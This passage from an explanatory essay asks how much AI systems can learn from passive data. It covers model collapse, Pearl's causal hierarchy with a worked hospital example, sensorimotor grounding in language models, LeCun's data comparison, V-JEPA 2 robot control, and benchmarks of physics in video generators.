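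Running out of text would mainly limit a model's knowledge of things people mention occasionally, since a larger collection would contain more mentions of them. It would have little effect on the model's knowledge of things people never write down.

### Text written by other models

Synthetic text, the most obvious replacement, can make rare things rarer. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each model learns from the previous one's output, the models gradually represent the original data less accurately, losing its unusual cases first. They called this model collapse.

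Suppose a collection has 1,000 sentences, and one of them mentions a left-handed waiter. A model learns all the frequencies perfectly and then writes 1,000 new sentences at random. The chance that none of them mentions the waiter is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, a second model trained only on the new sentences will never learn that he exists, and neither will any later model in the chain. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines the end point, total collapse, as a model that produces the same token every time. Real networks do not learn frequencies perfectly, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error besides random sampling: limits on what a network can represent, and imperfect training.

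Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this happens because each generation throws away the data before it. In their experiments, models did not collapse if developers kept the original data and added the synthetic text to it. The example shows why keeping it helps. Let v be the average squared error that one random batch of sentences introduces into the waiter's frequency. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after n generations the total is roughly

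v + v + v + … = nv

If every batch goes into a growing pool, the first synthetic batch makes up half of the pool, the second a third, and so on. Its error shrinks by the same factor, and the squared error by the square of it, so the total is roughly

v(1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) < 0.65v

However many generations follow, the error stays below this limit, and the original sentence about the waiter is still in the pool.

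Researchers still disagree about how much protection this gives. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one theoretical result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed, and another that accumulating data only delays it. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a pool with too much synthetic text can produce a worse model than the real data alone. Part of the disagreement is over terminology, since *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* warns that researchers use "model collapse" in several senses. In the strictest sense, an error that stops growing is not a collapse, though the model remains inaccurate. In the example, the original sentences would make up only a tenth of the pool after nine generations.

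The web is now a mixture of this kind. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed more than five million pages from 2019 to 2026, using pages from before 2022 to help correct for AI detectors' mistakes. They estimate that about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with fewer than 5 a year in the two years before. A page counts even if a person wrote it and used AI to revise it, so these figures do not measure how much web text is synthetic.

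The change has been fastest on sites that few others link to. The share was 27.5 per cent in the least connected group, compared with 11.6 per cent in the most connected, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The least connected sites belong to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Visokay and colleagues' examples include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville. People like these are the most likely to write about local practice that appears nowhere else. If the rabbit breeder asks a chatbot to write her page, the page may still have the correct address and prices, but the information about rabbits may come from other people's writing.

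Developers can deal with much of this by selecting their data. They can keep archives from before 2022, which contain very little AI-written text, and filter newer pages. But the old archives go further out of date every year, and a model needs recent pages to learn what has changed since. Detectors can't perfectly tell which of those pages are AI-written.

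## Can a system that only observes learn what its actions would do?

Even a complete and accurate record can fail to show what would have happened if people had acted differently. In the earlier coffee example, a system that had learned only that slow walkers spill more often could predict spills well and still give bad advice about how to walk.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, regards this as a general limit on learning from observation. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals.

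Questions of association are about which things tend to occur together. For example, a shop can learn from its sales records that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. Pearl writes P(y | x) for the probability of y given that we observe x.

Questions of intervention are about what would happen if somebody did something, such as doubling the price of toothpaste. A shop's sales records may include weeks when the price was high, but the shop may have raised it because demand was strong, and customers might react differently to a rise at another time. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y when somebody sets the value of x.

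Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For example, someone whose headache went away after they took aspirin may wonder whether it would have gone away anyway.

Pearl argues that answering a question at one level of his causal hierarchy requires information from that level or a higher one. He writes that passive observation alone can't establish the effects of an intervention, "regardless of how big the data". Next-token prediction looks like a clear case of association, since it fits probabilities of the form P(y | x). Shanahan's worry about a model that reports a dog whenever its input shows a kennel is also about association.

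### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients, half with a mild form of a disease and half with a severe form.

| Form | Treated | Recovered | Untreated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| Severe | 900 | 450 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All patients | 1,000 | 545 (54.5%) | 1,000 | 850 (85%) |

The treatment helps in both forms of the disease, but treated patients did far worse overall because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. A system that knew only whether each patient was treated would correctly predict that treated patients were less likely to recover, but it would be wrong to conclude that the hospital should stop treating them.

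If severity is the only thing that affected both the doctors' choices and the patients' recovery, Pearl's formula for the effect of treating everyone is

P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σ P(recovery | treatment, z) P(z)

where z is the severity and the sum covers both forms. Half of all patients have each form, so treating everyone would give 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 50% = 72.5 per cent. The same calculation for treating no one gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65 per cent. The figure of 54.5 per cent comes from weighting the two forms by their shares among treated patients, 10 and 90 per cent, which reflect the doctors' choices.

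If nobody recorded severity, only the bottom row would remain. That row fits a hospital where doctors treat the sickest patients and the treatment works. It also fits a hospital where doctors choose whom to treat by coin toss and the treatment lowers the recovery rate from 85 to 54.5 per cent. The right policy is to treat everyone in the first hospital and no one in the second. Data on a million more patients would make the two percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show which hospital the data came from.

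The bottom row does rule out some possibilities. If doctors had treated everyone, the 545 treated patients who recovered would still have recovered, and so would some number of the other 1,000, from none to all. The recovery rate would have been between about 27 and 77 per cent. By the same reasoning, if doctors had treated no one, the rate would have been between 42.5 and 92.5 per cent. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which policy is better.

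Adding a column for severity is not always enough either. Suppose the doctors tossed a coin to decide whom to treat, and nurses recorded severity a week later, after the treatment had made many patients worse. The table could contain exactly the same numbers, but treating everyone would now give 54.5 per cent. Pearl points out that the data here can neither confirm nor refute the assumptions behind his formula, so someone has to know how the numbers were produced.

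Even a perfect experiment can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose a trial shows that 50 per cent of severely ill patients recover with a treatment and 40 per cent without it, and a treated patient has recovered. If the treatment never prevents a recovery, four in five of the treated patients who recovered would have recovered anyway. But the results would be the same if the treatment prevented recovery in the 40 per cent who would have recovered without it and cured a different 50 per cent. In that case, the treatment caused this patient's recovery. Researchers cannot check directly, because they cannot both treat and not treat the same patient.

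Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, proved that such gaps are normal. They describe a world as a set of mechanisms, each of which determines one variable from others and outside influences. An intervention replaces one mechanism, such as the doctors' rule for choosing whom to treat, and leaves the rest alone. In almost all such worlds, in a precise mathematical sense of "almost all", complete information at one level does not determine the facts at the levels above it. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that without causal assumptions, observations never determine the results of every possible intervention.

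Bareinboim and colleagues show how observations, combined with partial knowledge of the mechanisms, can still be enough to calculate the effect of a particular action. A passive learner therefore needs some information about why things happened as they did, which more records of the same kind will not provide.

### Text contains reports of experiments

Text often records why people acted and what followed. In a letter, a doctor may explain that she prescribed a drug because the patient was getting worse, and a journal article may report a trial that randomly assigned patients to treatments. By learning to predict such an article, an LLM can learn the result of an intervention it did not carry out. Repair manuals, recipes and discussions of faulty programs also describe what people did and what happened next.

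In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) use this point to answer Pearl. They argue that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper. Pearl's limit depends on how the data were produced, regardless of who produced them.

Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a system could learn to do experiments by studying records of another system's experiments. Each episode had five variables, A to E, with a new random set of causal links between them. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed how the others changed. It then received a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and used the results to choose the best intervention. A network learned to predict the expert's actions from these records, without acting during training.

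In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then let the network act for itself in episodes where D was the strongest influence on E. To succeed, it had to discover this link through its own experiments and then use it. It earned close to the best possible reward, and its choices matched the optimal strategy more closely than they matched any of four shortcuts, including following correlations and repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value.

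In a version with ten variables, the network received a cue showing which five mattered in that episode. The expert experimented only on those five, and the network learned to do the same for combinations of variables not in its training data.

Another experiment showed how explanations can supply information missing from a record, as a note about the doctors' reasons would in the hospital. A network had to pick up an object that differed from the others in the right way, by colour, shape or texture. In the training data the rewarded object differed in all three ways at once, so the network could not tell from the rewards which difference mattered. But it also learned to predict written explanations of the rewards. It later chose objects by whichever feature the explanations described, such as shape or texture, so false explanations would presumably have misled it just as effectively.

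Finally, the researchers gave a verbal version of the game to Chinchilla, an LLM with 70 billion parameters that had learned only by predicting text. In this version, the player could change an object's features to find out which one earned the reward. The prompt contained four worked examples, in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could handle new episodes where the third feature mattered, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar features, so the test conditions were favourable.

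These worlds were small, with short lists of possible actions, and the expert made no mistakes. The network had learned from the records how to find causes, but it still had to intervene after training to work out the new links, because observing was not enough. A system that had learned this method well might propose a randomised trial of the hospital's treatment, but it would not know whether the treatment worked until it had run the trial or read about one.

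### When a model takes its own choices as evidence

Imitating experts is riskier if they knew something that is missing from the record. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices correctly learns that a prize follows whenever the expert opens a box.

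When the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks at random. It then predicts with certainty that the prize is there, although the chance is one half. The expert's choice was evidence of where the prize was, and the model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. In Pearl's notation, the model uses P(prize | box) where it needs P(prize | do(box)).

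Experience does not always correct the error quickly. In a second example, one of five slot machines pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60 per cent of the time, and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a model gives each machine a one in five chance of being best, plays machine 3 and loses. A loss is three times as likely if machine 3 is not the best, so the model should lower the probability that machine 3 is best to one in thirteen. But the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best. If the model treats its own choice as the expert's, it will raise the probability to one in three despite the loss.

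Ortega and colleagues show three 20-round sample runs for each model. The model that made this error settled on a wrong machine in two of its runs. The model that treated its past choices as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three of its runs.

An LLM can make the same error because each word it generates becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. A doctor might write "prescribed antibiotics" after examining a patient and finding an infection. A model that generated the same words without an examination might continue as if there had been an infection. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer tells it the menu has tacos instead, and the chatbot agrees, but when the customer asks again, it says cheeseburgers.

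The effect is small when the rest of the text reveals what the expert knew, but it can be large when the text is ambiguous and the model has no way to find out more. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model choose during training, then having an expert show what they would have done at that point. This requires an expert who knows the hidden facts and is available throughout. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered getting the same result from stored demonstrations alone an open problem. Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts may help in practice, because the outcomes depend on what the model did rather than on what an expert knew.

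Lampinen and colleagues' network avoided this problem because the record included the experiments its expert used to discover the causal links, so the network could later gather the same evidence. Demonstrations are therefore much more useful to a passive learner when they show how the person came to know what to do. A video of a skilled waiter may leave this out, though textbooks often include it.

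Giving a model a separate input for actions doesn't solve the problem by itself. Alaswad and colleagues argue that a model which predicts the next state from the current state and an action is better suited to questions about interventions than a next-token predictor, but they accept that it can still learn false causes from passive data. If such a model learned from the bottom row of the hospital's table, it would predict a recovery rate of 54.5 per cent when given the action "treat".

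### How language models do on causal questions

LLMs get some of their highest scores on causal questions about familiar things. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was right 97 per cent of the time about which of two named variables, such as altitude and temperature, causes the other. Moritz Willig and colleagues, whom Lampinen and colleagues quote, objected that LLMs recite causal knowledge that people have already written down. Someone who has only read that smoking causes cancer can still give sound advice about smoking, so recited knowledge is useful in a working model, but it doesn't help with causes that nobody has described.

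Other tests make recitation harder. In Zhijing Jin and colleagues' Corr2Cause, also from 2023, a model must decide whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations between variables with names like A and B. The usual score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the model accepts most of the valid claims and few invalid ones. GPT-4 scored 29, and random guessing scores about 20. In a 2025 study by Wentao Sun and colleagues, Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, scored 33. Its score rose to 48 when the prompt told it to write out the given relationships as a graph first.

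CLadder, another 2023 test from Jin and colleagues, covers all three of Pearl's levels. Its yes-or-no questions come with the causal links and the probabilities, as in the hospital example with severity included. GPT-4 answered 62 per cent correctly, or 70 per cent with a prompt that led it through the calculation step by step.

The low scores show that these models were poor at drawing causal conclusions from information they were given, not that they lacked the information. More capable models have appeared since, so the scores don't show how well current ones reason. A better reasoner would apply Pearl's formula correctly whenever the table included severity, but without that column it could at best recognize that the table didn't contain enough information to answer the question.

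### What capable agents must have learned

Two mathematical results start with an agent that already acts well. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered agents that keep making good decisions when their surroundings change. An agent's regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible. They proved that if the regret stays small across a large enough set of changes, the agent's choices must encode an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score, and that the model is exact if the regret is zero.

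A simplified version of their proof shows how choices can reveal a model. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly predicting whether a cup of coffee will spill. The researchers tell it the chance that somebody will knock the cup over, and that otherwise a person will carry it normally. As they raise that chance from zero, a perfect agent switches from predicting "no spill" to "spill" when the total probability of a spill reaches one half. If it switches at 37.5 per cent, its choices imply that a normally carried cup spills 20 per cent of the time, since 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. The researchers can then repeat this with a fuller cup. If the switching point moves, the agent's choices also reflect an effect of fullness on spilling.

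The result depends on several assumptions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable that matters, including ones it can't observe, although it is allowed to know which change has occurred. Its decision can affect the score directly but must not change anything else that determines the score, as when a forecaster predicts the weather. Pouring coffee would violate this condition, though Richens and Everitt expect the proof could work without it. The theorem also excludes some finely balanced worlds in which a cause makes no difference to the best decision.

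With other colleagues, Richens later proved a similar result about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. In *General agents contain world models*, the quantity to recover is P, the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The estimate P̂ obtained from the agent's choices satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of steps in the agent's goals, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For an action that succeeds 20 per cent of the time and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate could be wrong by as much as 60 percentage points if the goals have at most two steps, which would make the estimate useless. The largest possible error falls to 6 points with 101 steps and to about 2 with 1,001.

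The proof uses goals that can be met in either of two ways. For example, a maintenance robot may be asked to either repair a machine or find an engineer. A competent robot picks the option more likely to succeed, so its choice shows how likely the repair is to work. Longer goals allow finer comparisons. But the paper also proves that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, even perfect choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

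Besides a full view of the environment, this theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Human life does not fit these assumptions well, since customs change and death is irreversible. Even when the assumptions hold, an agent can do well without an accurate model of very rare events.

Pursuing new goals also takes less causal knowledge than adapting to new surroundings. If two things always change together, an agent may be able to plan well without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody interferes with one of them.

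Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered the world's rules with a small average error, even though every agent failed completely at some goals. These agents had learned from recordings of random actions. Such recordings resemble a randomised trial because the actions have no hidden reasons behind them, so a passive learner can study them without confusing the reasons for an action with its effects. Public records of human behaviour seldom have this property, because people usually act for reasons.

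Neither theorem shows how an agent acquires its model, because the conclusions hold whether the agent learned from text, learned through practice or was given hand-written rules by a programmer. An LLM-based agent's success at many tasks is some evidence that it has a causal model of them, but does not show whether the model came from pretraining or later practice. The theorems also require reliable performance across a specified set of goals and changes, and tests sample only some of these.

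Richens and Everitt conclude that if the available data cannot identify the causal model, no training method can produce an agent with the robustness their theorem describes. An LLM might give excellent advice about an established drug because its training text includes the trials. But if the only record of a new drug were the bottom row of the hospital's table, the LLM could not reliably tell whether to recommend it, however much it had read about other treatments.

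## How much of the physical world can be learned without a body?

Someone carrying a full cup of coffee across a room can feel its weight and heat, and notices when the coffee starts to slosh. A description may mention these sensations and a video may show their effects, but neither contains the sensations. Shanahan thought recordings of people's lives might give a machine a "vicarious embodiment". How far they do so depends on the kind of recording and what the system must do with it.

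### What text conveys about the senses

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) measured what language models know about sensations by asking them to rate 4,442 words on questions that thousands of people had already answered. Some questions were about feelings and general qualities, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Others were about the body, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it or through movements of the torso.

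The table gives rank correlations between the models' ratings and the average human ratings. A correlation of 1 means a model ranked the words in the same order as people did, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated.

| Rating | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor ratings (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Sensory and motor ratings (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy the word is to picture | 0.26 | 0.91 |
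| How far people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How far they experience it with the feet or legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The published version, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025), added two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. Because people disagree about such ratings, it also used a fairer standard. A model passed a comparison unless there was good evidence that it resembled individual people less than they resembled one another. The four models passed 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensorimotor ratings, 4 of 24 on sensory ratings and 2 of 20 on motor ratings. GPT-4 earned all six sensory and motor passes.

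GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the ratings most closely related to vision. How closely a rating was related to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Images are a plausible cause, but each company changed much else between its two models, so the experiment could not separate the effect of images from that of a larger network or better text.

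Later models have closed much of the sensory gap. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities, including colour, taste, emotion and movement. The best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. *The Grounding Gap* puts the highest correlation a model could reach at 0.89 in one place and 0.78 in another, so the remaining gap could be moderate or almost nothing. On sensory qualities, sufficiently large models rated words about as well as people do.

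Movement was the exception. Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation was 0.12 and Claude Opus 4.6's was 0.39, while a much smaller Llama model reached 0.53. It would be strange if the larger models knew less about movement. The result is based on a single question about whether the rater relates a word to self-motion, and the larger models may have interpreted it differently from people.

Chlapanis and colleagues also found that models leave out some aspects of experience that they can rate when asked. They asked people and models for the first four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. People tended to mention feelings and inner states, whereas the models relied more on verbal associations. No model's answers correlated with people's at more than 0.37, although two groups of people would agree almost perfectly.

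Training on a few thousand human ratings can bring out more of this information. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, compared how people and GPT-4o-mini arranged concepts by their sensory and motor qualities. In English, the correlation between the two arrangements rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after the model was trained on English ratings, and to 0.58 when it was trained on Dutch ratings instead. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but training on them also raised the correlation for movement from 0.11 to 0.35.

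The model can't have learned what every other object feels like from so few ratings. It more likely learned how people use the scale, and could then apply what it had already learned from text. The improvement was also narrow. The model's ratings hardly improved when Wu and colleagues trained it on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form.

In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how deeply language encodes sensory experience. The more deeply it does, the less distinct learning from words would be from learning from the senses. But even perfect ratings would show only that a model knows which parts of the body people use. A robot could know that carrying involves the hands and still not know how tightly to hold a paper cup.

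### What people born blind know about colour

The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person might learn the phrase "marigolds are yellow" and wrongly suppose that yellow was a texture. People blind from birth provide a test of his idea, since they can learn about colour only from what others say and write.

Blind people understand colour much better than Locke expected. *Consensus Paper: Current Perspectives on Abstract Concepts* reports that they know red is closer to orange than to green. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found that they also understand how colour relates to kinds of things. Blind participants understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to a National Eye Institute summary (2021). They could also make inferences about objects new to them. Barratt, writing for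 the British Psychological Society, concludes that this knowledge almost certainly comes from language.

The colours of particular things are harder to learn without sight. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people to sort the names of 30 animals into piles. The correlation between blind and sighted people's piles was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for skin texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put polar bears with sheep and swans because all three are white, while blind people's piles showed no such groups.

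This is surprising because colour was the easiest of the three to put into words, so blind people should have known it best if they had learned mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people had inferred most of what they knew about appearance from the kind of animal. A bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, and it flies, so it is probably shaped like a bird. But they could not use the same reasoning to work out that flamingos are pink.

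Blind people may also know a visual fact without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants named the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. The language models in the free-association test behaved similarly.

An LLM reads far more about flamingos than anyone could hear in a lifetime, so it should have less trouble than blind people do with the colours of particular things. Large models did well on the object colours discussed earlier. But blind people can still touch, smell and peel a banana, so their success shows that language can make up for one missing sense, not that it could replace all of them.

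### How much a child sees

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, argues that text contains too little information about the physical world. In early 2024 he supported this by comparing an LLM with a four-year-old child.

He assumed that the LLM had read 10 trillion tokens at about two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. He put the child's waking life at 16,000 hours, which is about 11 hours a day. Two optic nerves have about a million fibres each, and he assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second:

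16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

By this count the child has received 58 times as much data as the LLM, which LeCun rounded to 50.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the assumption of 10 bytes per second for each optic nerve fibre. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues estimated from recordings of guinea pig retinas that a human eye sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, or a little over one byte per second per fibre. LeCun used one byte in later talks, which reduces the child's total to about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. He also updated the text to 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, and now says a child has seen about as much data as the largest LLMs were trained on. At four bytes per token, the 36 trillion tokens that Qwen reported would slightly exceed the child's total.

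So the child no longer clearly gets more data. The number of bytes is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, while a page of text may summarise years of work. LeCun replies that a learner needs this repetition, because it can find patterns only in data that are partly predictable.

Blind children receive none of these bytes through their eyes and still learn to walk, pour drinks and talk, which weakens the argument further. The argument still holds for content, because watching or handling a thousand cups gives a learner details about how liquids move that almost nobody writes down. If the lack of such details is the main problem with text, video should help a great deal.

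### Predicting what matters instead of every pixel

The simplest way to learn from video is to predict the next frame pixel by pixel, much as an LLM predicts the next token. LeCun objects that most visual detail is unpredictable and unimportant. When a cup of coffee tips over, it is easy to predict that the coffee will run across the table, but not where each drop will go.

Suppose a pixel will be either black (0) or white (1), with equal probability. A network trained to minimise its average squared error will predict 0.5, because this gives an error of 0.25, whereas choosing black or white gives an average error of 0.5. Its picture of the future is therefore a grey blur. Modern video generators avoid the blur by producing one possible future instead of an average. LeCun's other complaint, that they use much of their capacity on details nobody needs, still applies.

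In 2022 he proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts an abstract representation of the missing part of a scene. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, applies this to video. An encoder, a network that turns video into lists of numbers, receives a clip with large regions hidden. A second network, the predictor, then tries to work out what the encoder would have produced for the hidden regions. In simplified form, training minimises

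‖P(E(x), m) − Ē(y)‖₁

Here x is the visible part of the clip, y is the full clip, m marks the hidden places, E is the encoder and P is the predictor. The bars stand for the total absolute difference at the hidden places only.

If the encoder gave the same numbers for every video, the predictor would always be right, but the network would have learned nothing. To prevent this, the target comes from Ē, a copy of the encoder whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the original's. Training never adjusts Ē directly to make the predictions easier.

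This favors an encoder that leaves out whatever it can't predict, such as the path of each drop. But unpredictable things sometimes matter. Someone carrying coffee needs to know whether a guest is about to step backwards, which is hard to predict, and the objective treats it the same as the flicker of a candle.

### What V-JEPA 2 learned from a million hours

Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on a million images and a million hours of video. That is over 60 times as many hours as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake, though the video has a much lower resolution. In a test on kitchen videos, the trained model had to predict what a person would do one second later. Its five best guesses included the correct action about 40 per cent of the time, a large improvement on earlier systems.

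Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta had tested the previous version, V-JEPA, the way psychologists test infants. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible. In an impossible video, for example, an object passes behind a screen and never comes out. They counted the model as correct if its prediction error was higher for the impossible video. It was right 98 per cent of the time on one set of videos, while models that predicted pixels were close to chance. Even a version trained on about a week of video did better than chance.

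The success did not extend to IntPhys 2, a harder and more varied benchmark that Meta released in 2025. Most models scored close to chance on it, while people were nearly perfect. V-JEPA had learned some regularities about solid objects, but not well enough to apply them in complicated scenes.

To control a robot, V-JEPA 2 also had to predict the effects of actions. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm, which included the arm's movements. That was about 0.006 per cent as much data as the ordinary video, measured in hours. The recordings came from many attempts at many tasks, with no labels showing which had succeeded.

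They then gave the robot a picture of the result they wanted. The system generated several hundred sequences of movements, predicted the representation each would lead to, and chose the one whose prediction was closest to the representation of the picture. The arm made the first movement of that sequence, and the system took a new image and planned again. This took about 16 seconds per movement.

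V-JEPA 2 controlled robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to its training data. The arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 per cent. Octo, an earlier robot model trained on far more robot data, succeeded in 15 and 10 per cent. But the researchers gave V-JEPA 2 pictures of intermediate stages, such as the gripper holding the cup, and its performance was sensitive to the position of the camera.

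In terms of the four tests, the million hours gave the system a good way of describing scenes, and the robot recordings taught it how one arm's actions change them. The result is encouraging evidence that a system can learn mostly by observation, though moving a cup across a table is much easier than carrying a full cup through a crowd.

### Physical laws or familiar cases?

Video generators may produce convincing splashes and shadows either because they have learned how things move or because their training data included many similar clips. To distinguish these explanations, Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model?*, trained networks on videos of simulated balls that moved at a constant speed, collided or fell. They made all the videos themselves, so they knew exactly what was in each network's training data.

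The networks predicted the motion almost perfectly when the speeds and sizes were within the range of their training data. Outside that range, their errors were many times larger, and neither bigger networks nor more data fixed this. For new combinations of familiar objects, though, increasing the number of scene types in training from 6 to 60 reduced the share of physically abnormal videos from 67 to 10 per cent.

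In one experiment, the training videos contained only fast balls, some moving left and some moving right. When the network received the opening frames of a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball turn round and go left. A slow ball is close to both kinds of training example, and the network appeared to follow the leftward ones. A network that had learned the law of constant motion would have kept the ball moving right. Like the network trained on planetary orbits, this one predicted familiar cases very well without learning the rule behind them.

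These networks were trained only on coloured shapes. Commercial video generators are trained on far more varied footage, so fewer situations fall outside their training data. Saman Motamed and colleagues tested such generators in early 2025 with a benchmark called Physics-IQ. They filmed 66 real events, such as a ball rolling into a row of dominoes, twice each from three angles. They then gave each model the beginning of an event and had it generate the next five seconds. The score compares where, when and how much things move in the generated and real videos. A score of 100 means that the generated video differs from the real one no more than a second recording of the same event does.

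The best of the eight models scored below 30. OpenAI's Sora made the most realistic videos by one measure but scored only about 10, so making videos look realistic was a separate ability from making things move correctly.

Scores have risen since. The winner of a competition based on Physics-IQ later in 2025 scored about 63. Its developers generated many candidate videos and used V-JEPA 2 to favour those that best matched its predictions. The generator could evidently produce more accurate videos than it usually did, and a model never trained to generate images could help to find them. Even so, 63 leaves a clear gap, and the system was given several opening frames, while some of the earlier models had only one.

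*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, September 2025) found evidence in favour of video models. It tested Veo 3, a commercial video generator, on tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. Given a picture and an instruction, the model could often outline the objects in a scene, show how a tool would be used, or move a marker through a maze. Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of five-by-five mazes at least once in ten attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Veo 2, the previous version.

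A library of similar clips would not explain such a range of skills very well. But one success in ten attempts is a generous standard for a system that has to act, because it may get only one try. A language model rewrites the user's instruction before Veo 3 receives it and could have contributed to some of the answers, though the researchers checked that a language model could not solve several of the tasks from the picture alone.

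The two sets of results are compatible. Models trained on varied video learn things that transfer to many new tasks, but they also make mistakes that a simple physical law would rule out. Anyone who uses such a model should know which situations are far from its training data.

### Generated worlds that respond to actions

Ordinary video generators produce a finished clip, while interactive ones have to respond to what the user does, which is closer to the test of intervention. Interactive generators are difficult to train because most internet video does not record actions, such as which button a player pressed, in a form that a network can use.

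Google DeepMind's first Genie model (2024) showed how to infer actions from video. One network compared each frame of a game with the next and described the change with one of eight codes. A second network predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and that code. Eight codes can't describe a whole picture, so training favoured using them for the most useful information, usually the player's action. Genie learned this from 30,000 hours of recorded games without labelled actions, and users could play inside the worlds it generated.

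This method works well if one character causes most of the changes. But in a crowded room, a code might stand for the waiter's step, a guest's gesture or a camera movement. The method can also have the last section's problem of hidden reasons, because players jump when they see a gap, not at random.

Genie 3, which DeepMind announced in August 2025, generates a world from a written description. It produces 24 frames per second and keeps the world consistent for several minutes. In one demonstration, a user paints a wall, looks away, then looks back and finds the paint still there. The model's visual memory goes back about a minute, which would be a serious weakness in modeling a house, where it might need to remember a cup somebody left an hour ago. DeepMind also said that the range of actions is limited and that the model has difficulty with several independent characters. It did not say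 in the announcement how much video or action data the model had needed.

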